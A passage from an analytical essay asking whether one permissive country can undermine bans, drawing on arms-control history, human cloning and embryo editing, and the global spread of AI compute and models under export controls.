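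Between the world wars, Britain and other naval powers limited the number and size of large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in the open and spies could count them. They failed to agree on similar limits for aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found out how low its stocks of war material were.

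During the Cold War, satellites could monitor missiles in fixed silos, and the superpowers agreed to limit those first. Checking limits on smaller missiles with mobile launchers required inspections on the ground. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 allowed much narrower inspections, with a sensor at one missile plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Both countries destroyed their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a new intermediate-range missile.

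The arms races in these examples account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. The Biological Weapons Convention also fits the model. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the convention, saying they would endanger its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The model is less helpful for understanding what happens after a state is caught cheating. It includes only two states, and the one watching can always respond. In Syria and North Korea, dozens of governments knew about the cheating, and each could hope that another would take on the burden of stopping it.

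### Which bans held?

The table compares seven agreements by three features that might explain how they fared. The ratings are rough.

| Weapon and year of agreement | Military value | Easy to detect? | Scarce input? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 | High | Yes | Big shipyards | Limits held until the mid-1930s |
| Nuclear, 1968 | Very high | The material, yes | Yes | Nine states have them |
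| Biological, 1972 | Doubtful | No | No | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Medium | With inspections | No | Destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Chemical, 1993 | Low against a modern army | Large stocks only | No | Declared stocks gone; Syria cheated |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | No | No | Held so far |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Depends on the neighbours | No | No | Five members left in 2025–26 |

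Low military value seems to be enough on its own for a limit to last. Armies have done without blinding lasers, even though almost anyone could make them and nobody checks for them. But a weapon's value can change. Finland and Poland came to see landmines as more useful and withdrew from the treaty banning them. Limits on very useful weapons have lasted only where other countries could detect production or keep the ingredients scarce, and even then some countries acquired the weapons or withdrew from the agreements.

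The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit the capabilities they consider critical to their goals. This dismissal is too sweeping, since the Soviet Union did scrap a whole class of missiles. But the countries that gave up on nuclear weapons under American pressure were mostly friends or dependants, so they are weak evidence of what a strong rival would agree to. The institute also says that Washington tends to keep agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and the Soviet biological weapons programme supports this.

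The table omits civilian usefulness, which probably matters a great deal. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) points out that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states do not want to lose the civilian ones. Civilians had no need for battleships or blinding lasers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have made limits on tanks and bombers much easier to check by also banning civilian motor vehicles and aircraft. No government would have accepted such a ban.

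Changes of government also affect whether states accept limits on weapons. South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending, and the Soviet Union accepted inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, argues that such political upheaval can make arms control possible. Upheaval can also end arms control, as it did when Japan's government turned against the naval treaties in the 1930s.

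Seven cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, since three yes-or-no features already give eight possible combinations. The cases also aren't independent, because the same few powers, above all the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, shaped most of them. And governments mostly sign treaties they expect to be able to keep, so the list leaves out the weapons they wanted too much to discuss.

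## What happened with human cloning, embryo editing and embryo selection?

The customers for cloning, embryo editing and embryo selection are parents, whereas governments decide whether to build weapons. Fertility laboratories in more than a hundred countries already have much of the equipment, and patients can travel to them, so far more countries could host these practices than could build a nuclear bomb. If one permissive country is enough to defeat a ban, the effect should be easy to see with these technologies.

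### Would bans send the practice abroad?

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton biologist Lee Silver predicted that parents and the market would decide how people used genetics in reproduction, whatever governments wanted. Gregory Stock, then head of a UCLA programme on medicine and technology, made a similar case in *Redesigning Humans* (2002). He expected the tools for altering embryos to come out of ordinary medical research, which no government would want to stop. He argued that banning their use in embryos would push the practice abroad or underground, where only people with money could get it.

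The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued for regulating biotechnology in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He accepted that patients and scientists can get round a national ban by moving, and that governments worry about falling behind countries with looser rules. He concluded that regulation has to become international, though countries must first pass laws of their own. He also rejected the idea that a law has failed once somebody breaks it, since murders happen in every country and nobody thinks that is a reason to legalise murder.

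Fukuyama's comparison is a good one if one breach doesn't lead to others, but less good if the first healthy child persuades other parents to follow, and then other governments. Stock and Silver expected something like the second outcome. So it matters whether one permissive country is supposed to be enough for a first case, a small trade in patients from elsewhere, or general adoption.

### Cloning

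To clone an animal, scientists put the nucleus of one of its cells into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. After a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning people, and France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should make cloned babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for research, which the Bush administration also wanted to ban. UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports that efforts to write a binding treaty failed.

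The General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). It asks members to ban all forms of human cloning as "incompatible with human dignity". Britain voted against it because it made no exception for research, and said that British research would continue as before, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Almost all governments opposed reproductive cloning, but they failed to write a treaty against it because some insisted on banning cloning for research too.

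Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA.

The bans can't be the whole explanation. The United States has no federal statute against cloning a person, although some states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says nobody may try it without its permission. Many other countries have no law on the subject, so a clinic that wanted to clone someone could have operated in one of them.

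The procedure is also dangerous. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They put 79 embryos made with cells from a fetus into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Copying an adult human would require adult cells. When the scientists used cells from adult monkeys, they put 181 embryos into 42 surrogates. Two infants were born, and both soon died.

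Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning offers no country a quick advantage. That explains why no state has a cloning programme, but not why no private clinic has produced a cloned child, since parents who wanted one would hardly care about national advantage. The more likely reason is that very few people want a clone badly enough to accept the miscarriages and deaths, when infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm. The bans may help keep demand low, because nobody can openly invest in making the procedure safer. But with so little demand, cloning is a weak test of whether a ban can hold.

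### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants, has a clearer medical purpose than cloning, and one scientist has already done it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, who worked in southern China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. A court later revealed a third child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. He Jiankui served a three-year prison sentence and had to pay a fine of about $430,000.

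Harari and others have used China as their example of the country that would go ahead while the rest held back, but the Chinese state did not adopt the technology. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) write in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the ethics committee responsible for He Jiankui's experiment did not follow the rules. A court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, and China then amended its Civil Code and Criminal Law to forbid implanting edited embryos. The first case therefore needed only a determined scientist and poor supervision, not a permissive country.

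No other country followed. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness and said that parents rather than scientists should decide, but the Russian authorities did not approve his proposal. Since leaving prison, He Jiankui has vowed to resume his embryo editing work, as Stein (2025) reported for NPR.

Laboratory research fits the one-country argument much better. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou became the first to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Most Western scientists disapproved, and many people abroad concluded that China's rules were too lax. Within five years, researchers had published more than ten embryo-editing papers, and Zou and colleagues say the controversy has since disappeared in many countries. In 2026 teams in the United States and Britain edited embryos with a more precise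 tool that Chinese researchers had first used on embryos in 2017.

It isn't clear that China's lead caused this. British law already allowed scientists to edit embryos for research under licence, and better tools may have mattered more than the early results. Still, the taboo on research weakened after scientists in one country broke it, while the taboo on births from edited embryos survived a much more public violation. One difference is that a laboratory experiment creates no child who could be harmed.

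### Laws, silence and the South African guidelines

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. Seventy prohibited heritable editing outright and five more did so with possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The other 31 had no clear position or no policy, and none of the 106 explicitly permitted it. Darnovsky, who directed the Center, an advocacy group critical of embryo editing, thought a global agreement "could be within reach".

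Someone who accepts the one-country argument could point out that about 120 of the world's 195 countries had no prohibition that the researchers had found, counting the 31 without a clear rule and the roughly 90 outside the survey. But six years later, The Guardian (2026) still counted no country that allowed the practice. A missing law is only weak permission, because a clinic also needs a building, an embryologist willing to risk a career, and some confidence that the government won't shut it down once the press reports on it.

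South Africa's research ethics council added a section on heritable editing to its guidelines in May 2024. Almost nobody noticed until October, when Baylis and Hasson (2024) warned in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that the country appeared to be the first to explicitly permit the creation of genetically modified children. The council's chair replied that the wording might have caused confusion but legalised nothing, because the National Health Act still prohibited the practice (Daily Maverick, 2024). South African scholars debated the section in a medical journal, where the letter *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (2025) supported it. By mid-2025 the council had withdrawn the section, as Mahomed, Ramsay and Pepper (2025) reported in *Section on heritable human genome editing withdrawn*.

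This is a small example of the pressure to conform that Hanson describes. Criticism from abroad and at home helped to close a possible opening within about a year, without a treaty or threat of sanctions. It was an easy case, though, because the council said it had never meant to create one.

The scientific consensus behind these laws is also provisional. Most of the leading bodies say that heritable editing is not yet safe enough, rather than that nobody should ever do it, so the case for a ban on safety grounds weakens as the technique improves. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved the practice from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In May 2025 three organisations that promote gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium and estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

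### Start-ups looking for a country

Until 2025, nobody with much money wanted to challenge the ban. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American start-ups interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. The best funded, Preventive, has raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Fortune, 2025).

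Some of these companies have behaved as Stock predicted. Katherine Long, who investigated Preventive for the Wall Street Journal, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company was considering research in the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. Preventive says it won't bring a baby to term until it has shown that the technology is safe. A co-founder of Bootstrap Bio has suggested running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Max Berry, co-founder of another company, told an audience in Berkeley that with enough money "you could probably get this done" abroad within one or two years.

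The Emirates may be less permissive than this suggests. Baylis and colleagues listed the country among five that prohibit heritable editing with possible exceptions, so "legal" may refer to laboratory research, or the rule may have changed since their survey. But a company with $30 million would look for a government that can grant exceptions.

Cathy Tie, who was briefly married to He Jiankui, has chosen to work in the United States. Her first embryo-editing company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its successor, Origin Genomics, says it will operate only in that country. Every year, Congress attaches a rider to its spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Broad Institute, which licenses the most precise editing tools, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. According to the Center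 for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie hopes to get around the federal rules through "Right to Try" laws, which several states have passed to give patients access to unapproved treatments. Her plan follows the same logic as the one-country argument, except that it needs only one state to allow the work.

The headline of Kleeman (2026), *'There is no way to stop this'*, quotes Tie. But embryo editing still has technical problems. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported editing embryos with base editors, which change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The team found none of the extensive damage that CRISPR can cause, but in most of the edited embryos some cells carried the change and others did not, a condition called mosaicism. When the researchers delivered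 the editor as RNA instead of protein, the embryos stopped developing. Mosaicism is a serious problem for clinics because they can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look perfect while other cells are faulty. The team thinks that editing the egg sooner, five to twelve hours after fertilisation, could prevent mosaicism.

The market for preventing disease is also tiny. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing helps when every embryo would inherit the disease. Researchers who studied 19 disorders estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The numbers are larger elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples would have only embryos with sickle cell mutations, but Californian investors do not have these couples in mind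 as customers.

Berry drew the conclusion that others avoid when one of his slides said that editing embryos "is Only for Enhancement". If enhancement is the main market, the companies have a technical problem, because intelligence depends on a great many genes and nobody can yet safely edit more than a few. The birth of a baby from an edited embryo in a permissive country is quite plausible within a few years. A large market would need either much better tools or parents willing to pay for changes that make little difference.

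Other countries could still discourage that trade. Some Australian states make it a crime for residents to pay a surrogate mother overseas, even where this is legal. A government could treat embryo editing the same way. However, prosecutors have rarely used the surrogacy laws, and few judges would want to punish a family after the child is born.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own. A child inherits them only from its mother. If the mother's mitochondria are faulty, doctors can move her nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy ones. The baby has DNA from three people, although well under 1 per cent comes from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

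The first such birth was a clear example of jurisdiction shopping, moving research, a business or a patient to a country whose law permits what the home country forbids. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. The clinic prepared the eggs in New York and transferred an embryo in Mexico, where Zhang said there were "no rules". A boy was born in April 2016. A clinic in Kyiv then used a related technique to treat infertility, and Zhang's company helped market it to foreign patients. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop promoting the technique in the United States.

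In Britain, by contrast, Parliament voted to allow mitochondrial donation in February 2015, after several years of scientific reviews and public consultation. The vote came fourteen months before the birth in Mexico. The regulator approves patients one at a time. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight babies born to seven women. Australia changed its law in 2022 to allow the technique, beginning with a clinical trial.

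So one permissive country was enough for a first birth, and a few more supported a small trade. But Zhang's work in Mexico didn't lead Britain to legalize mitochondrial donation, because Britain had already decided to do so. It also didn't force the United States to follow. The yearly rider covers mitochondrial donation too, and American clinics still can't legally offer it a decade after a New York clinic arranged the first birth.

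The British exception has not yet widened either. Newcastle University (2026) says that editing embryos to prevent diseases such as cystic fibrosis would still be illegal in the UK. Stock could answer that eleven years is a short time and that Parliament has already accepted one kind of heritable change. Fukuyama could answer that legislators chose that change openly and have kept it under control. Both are right about this case, so it does little to settle their disagreement about enhancement.

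### Choosing among embryos

With embryo selection, one permissive country has come much closer to making other countries' rules ineffective. Parents going through IVF have several embryos tested and, without altering any, choose one with a polygenic score they like. The score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height, intelligence or the risk of heart disease. In the United States, companies such as Orchid and Nucleus Genomics sell these predictions openly. Altman and Elon Musk have been among the industry's customers, according to Live Science (2026).

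British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, which do not include low intelligence. But patients have a legal right to their data. The Guardian found in December 2025 that couples were asking British clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight, an American company that charges up to $50,000 to score embryos for traits including IQ. The regulator says that clinics should not use such scores to choose an embryo, but a couple can ask for a particular embryo without giving the real reason.

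Only a data file has to cross a border for this, and a couple might want the same file for legitimate medical reasons. A British research project has also helped a foreign company build a product that British clinics may not sell. In 2024 the newspaper reported that another American start-up, Heliospect, had used data from UK Biobank, which holds the DNA and health records of half a million British volunteers.

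This is a real loophole, and Britain would find it hard to close without stopping patients from seeing their own records. But embryo scoring is still far from general adoption. In 2023 IVF accounted for only 2.6 per cent of American births, and many of those parents never bought a score. IVF itself is a bigger barrier than the price of a score, because most people conceive at no cost and would not go through weeks of injections and an operation for a modest statistical advantage.

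As with AI, people who would rather nobody used the technology may feel they have to use it. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects many users of embryo editing to be "people who may do it reluctantly". Contributors to Live Science similarly fear that embryo selection will start a "genetic arms race" between families competing for places at the same schools and companies. A national ban can limit that race even if some parents get around it, because a British child competes mainly with other British children, and few of them will have parents who spent $50,000 on scoring embryos.

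### Could a country gain an advantage?

Harari's scenario requires a state that enhances enough of its population to put its rivals at a disadvantage, not just a few rich customers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that once one country had set an example and the results began to show, others would have strong reasons to follow, because they would otherwise risk becoming "cognitive backwaters".

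Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what selection could do. The expected gain in IQ from choosing the best of n embryos is roughly

gain = 15 × e(n) × √(v/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, and e(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. The division by two accounts for the embryos of one couple varying less than the whole population. For ten embryos, e(n) is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a highly predictive score, with v at one half, which gives 11.5 points. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used a v of about one third and got 9 points. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues calculated that the scores then available would give about 2.5 points.

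Suppose a government achieved the 9-point gain for every child born from now on, which would require IVF for every pregnancy. If people work from age 20 to 60, this would not affect the workforce for twenty years. After thirty years, a quarter of workers would have been selected as embryos, and the average among workers would have risen by a little over 2 points. If only a tenth of births involved selection, the rise would be about 0.2 points, which a rival country would have trouble noticing.

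Averages understate the effect on science, however, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. A gain of 9 points multiplies the share of people with an IQ above 145 by about six. If a tenth of births gained that much, a country would eventually have about 50% more people with IQs that high. A government that cared mainly about producing exceptional engineers might think this worth paying for.

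The delay of a generation both weakens and strengthens the pressure to follow. At first a rival loses little by waiting to see whether the children turn out healthy and clever. But if it waits the full twenty years for proof, its own first selected adults will arrive forty years after the leader began. By then half of the leader's workforce would be selected, and the workforce as a whole would be about 4.5 points ahead on average, under the generous assumption of universal use. That is a noticeable advantage, but the slower country could see it coming for decades and could respond by improving its schools or admitting more skilled immigrants, perhaps including some of the leader's enhanced citizens. Barnett and colleagues think bans fail when a technology is quick and has no substitute. National enhancement is slow and has substitutes, so it looks more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons.

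Making eggs and sperm from stem cells could change this. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and much larger effects if combined with this technique. A laboratory could then breed several generations of embryos in a dish and select from each generation, without waiting for children to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting one embryo in ten for five generations could raise IQ by up to 65 points. Scientists have bred mice from eggs made this way, but nobody has reported a human birth. Even if the technique worked in humans, the first children would take about twenty years to become adults.

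Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group that organised the Berkeley meeting where Berry spoke, wants to produce a more intelligent generation, partly so that it can deal with dangerous AI. A child conceived this month would turn twenty in 2047, so the plan depends on AI developers taking at least that long to build it.

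## How fast does advanced AI spread from the countries that build it?

A couple who want their embryos scored for IQ only have to send a data file abroad. A trained AI model is also a file, so anyone with suitable hardware, in any country, can run a copy on the day its developer publishes it. Training a model takes buildings full of chips that very few companies can make, and so far only two countries have been able to train one of the best models. Using AI throughout an economy takes years, even in the countries that built it. Whether a willing country could break a ban on AI therefore depends on whether the ban forbids training models, running them, or using them throughout an economy.

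### Why is a leading model so hard to train?

The United States and China do nearly all of the computing used to train the most capable models, as Poleg calculated from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American.

The supply of chips is the main constraint on other countries. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the American company Nvidia supplies more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, the most advanced of which come only from the Dutch company ASML. The fast memory beside the processor comes mostly from South Korea. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply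 chain into 137 elements, and no country has all of them at home.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Germany, Japan and France once led in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found in May 2025 that they had marginal shares of the big AI clusters.

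Most governments control even less than these figures suggest. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is outside the United States. A government could seize an American data centre on its soil, but it would need people who could run it and could expect to receive no more chips.

A large training run of 10²⁷ calculations, the limit that Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could enforce for some time, would take about 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days. This assumes that each H100, a 2022 model that analysts usually use as the unit for counting chips, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a realistic 40 per cent of its top speed. The chips would cost about $7 billion at $25,000 each and draw roughly 400 megawatts. Stanford HAI counted the equivalent of 17.1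 million H100s worldwide, so the run would use less than 2 per cent of the total.

The leading companies spend far more than that. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

China has plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen report that its vast programme of building power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Skilled staff tend to go where the chips are. Dan Wang writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that Chinese researchers move to American laboratories for the compute and colleagues as well as the pay.

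China is also the only country close to having its own supply of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will make 6 million. Huawei's best chip this year is about half as fast as an H100, and its total output of compute is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China.

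A four-year lag matters a great deal in a race but less under a ban, because a country can reach the forbidden level without beating anyone to it. Huawei's 2026 output is about 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the run of 10²⁷ calculations needs. China could therefore break that limit with its own chips if it could still get foreign memory. Without that memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

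### How quickly does a limit on training become easier to break?

The forbidden level also gets cheaper to reach, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu used estimates from computer vision. For language models, EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies this halving time to the run of 10²⁷ calculations.

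| Compute needed halves every | Calculations needed after five years | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| (Today) | 10²⁷ | 290,000 |
| 14 months | 5 × 10²⁵ | 15,000 |
| 8 months | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| 5 months | 2.4 × 10²³ | 70 |

At the middle estimate, the compute requirement halves seven and a half times in five years, falling by a factor of about 180. By mid-2025, developers had already trained more than 30 models with about twice the reduced amount. At the fast end of the estimates, an ambitious university could meet the requirement. A run of 10²³ calculations costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026).

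The estimate has a wide range and comes from models released up to 2023, so the current pace may be different. There are recent examples of large efficiency gains. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). But it may not match Grok 4 on other benchmarks, and a model with fewer parameters can still take a lot of compute to train.

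Without a ban, cheaper training doesn't let followers overtake the leaders, because the leaders use the same methods on much bigger machines. Under a ban, the leaders would stop and the forbidden level of capability would stay fixed, so each improvement in training methods would bring more countries within reach of it. Also banning large experiments would slow these improvements, as noted in the discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu, but probably would not end them.

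### Do followers catch up by copying?

Countries that follow don't have to invent these methods, because Google published the transformer and much of the later research is public too. China has become a large contributor to that research, with 41 per cent of the top papers, according to a Caixin Global (2026) digest of Stanford's latest AI Index.

They can also learn from a rival's finished model through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies are closing the gap this way without permission. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind because that is how long it takes to distil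 an American model and release the result.

Differences in compute could also explain a steady lag. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given result has halved every 8 months. Together, these trends raise the leaders' effective compute about thirteenfold a year. Wang estimates that China has a seventh of the leader's compute. A country in that position would reach each level about nine months after the leader, as long as its own compute grew at the same rate. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This rough calculation leaves little about the lag that only distillation could explain. Individual companies may depend on distillation more. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times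 as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### Published models

An open-weight release gives a trained model to people who could never have afforded the chips to train it. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable hard drive, and the model would run on 16 H100s, which together cost less than a million dollars. Any government could afford that, including North Korea's. A spy who copied the weights of an unpublished model would get the same benefit, so a ban on publishing weights would also require good security at AI companies.

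The best open models are a few months behind the best publicly available closed models. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap shows no clear trend across earlier open models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

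Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In hacking, where a short lag would be especially worrying, the best open model is 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

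The choice of test may explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train models on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But even if the true lag were a full year, open models with a dangerous ability that one American company developed could be on hard drives all over the world by the end of it.

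The spread of AI through open models depends on developers continuing to publish them. Only a few companies train open models near the frontier, and the best recent ones are Chinese, so one or two governments could stop future models from spreading this way. No government could recall the models that people have already downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

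### From one copy to a whole economy

Even if a country gets a copy of an advanced AI model for free, its supply of chips limits how much it can gain from it. Sixteen chips may be enough for an office or a small team of hackers. Doing a large share of a country's office work, or running a million research agents at once, would take data centres like those the leading developers use for training.

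Renting chips loosens that limit for ordinary business use. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A firm in Jakarta can use the Chinese model Kimi even if Indonesia has no large cluster of its own. Small models spread even more easily. Mozilla mentions East African farmers who can get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf, even without a signal.

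Advanced AI spreads more slowly because firms have to reorganise their work, connect the model to their records and check its mistakes. Juhász and Steinwender found that industrial machines also spread slowly because people had to learn to run them. Revenue is a rough measure of how widely customers have adopted AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although free models and lower prices explain some of the gap.

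These different speeds matter for the one-country argument. A criminal or terrorist needs only one copy of a dangerous model, so harm from misuse can spread within months. The economic pressure on a country that holds back builds over years. Military advantage could come sooner, since an army can concentrate its chips on a few uses.

### Did export controls slow China or help it?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. These controls are the best available test of whether some countries can withhold the means to build AI from others. Brookings lists the controls and limited capital among the reasons Chinese companies are short of compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that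 its capacity is about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Many restricted chips have reached China despite the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traced other restricted chips to Chinese universities. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips ended up in China.

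Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's foreign cloud capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date, because in November Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation (Parekh, 2026).

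Critics say export controls have pushed China to build what it can no longer buy. Parekh notes that Chinese AI increasingly depends on Huawei, which the US government tried to ruin during Donald Trump's first term. China's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips also shields Huawei from competition. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* calls restricting access "a delaying action at best".

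American export controls made compute scarce in China and also gave Huawei a protected market, though China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. So far the shortage has been the larger effect, since Huawei makes much less than Nvidia. The protected market could matter more over a longer period, because a China that makes all its own chips can ignore an American embargo. Forecasts from companies with money at stake deserve some suspicion. Anthropic, which argues for tighter controls, competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia would like to sell more chips.

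If a ban is meant to gain time, delaying the technology's spread serves its purpose. But the US chip export controls did not ban AI. The US kept using the technology itself, as Britain did with its textile machines, so China had a strong reason to get around the controls. Under a joint limit, governments would have less reason to cheat and could verify compliance by tracking chips together.

### How many countries could break a ban?

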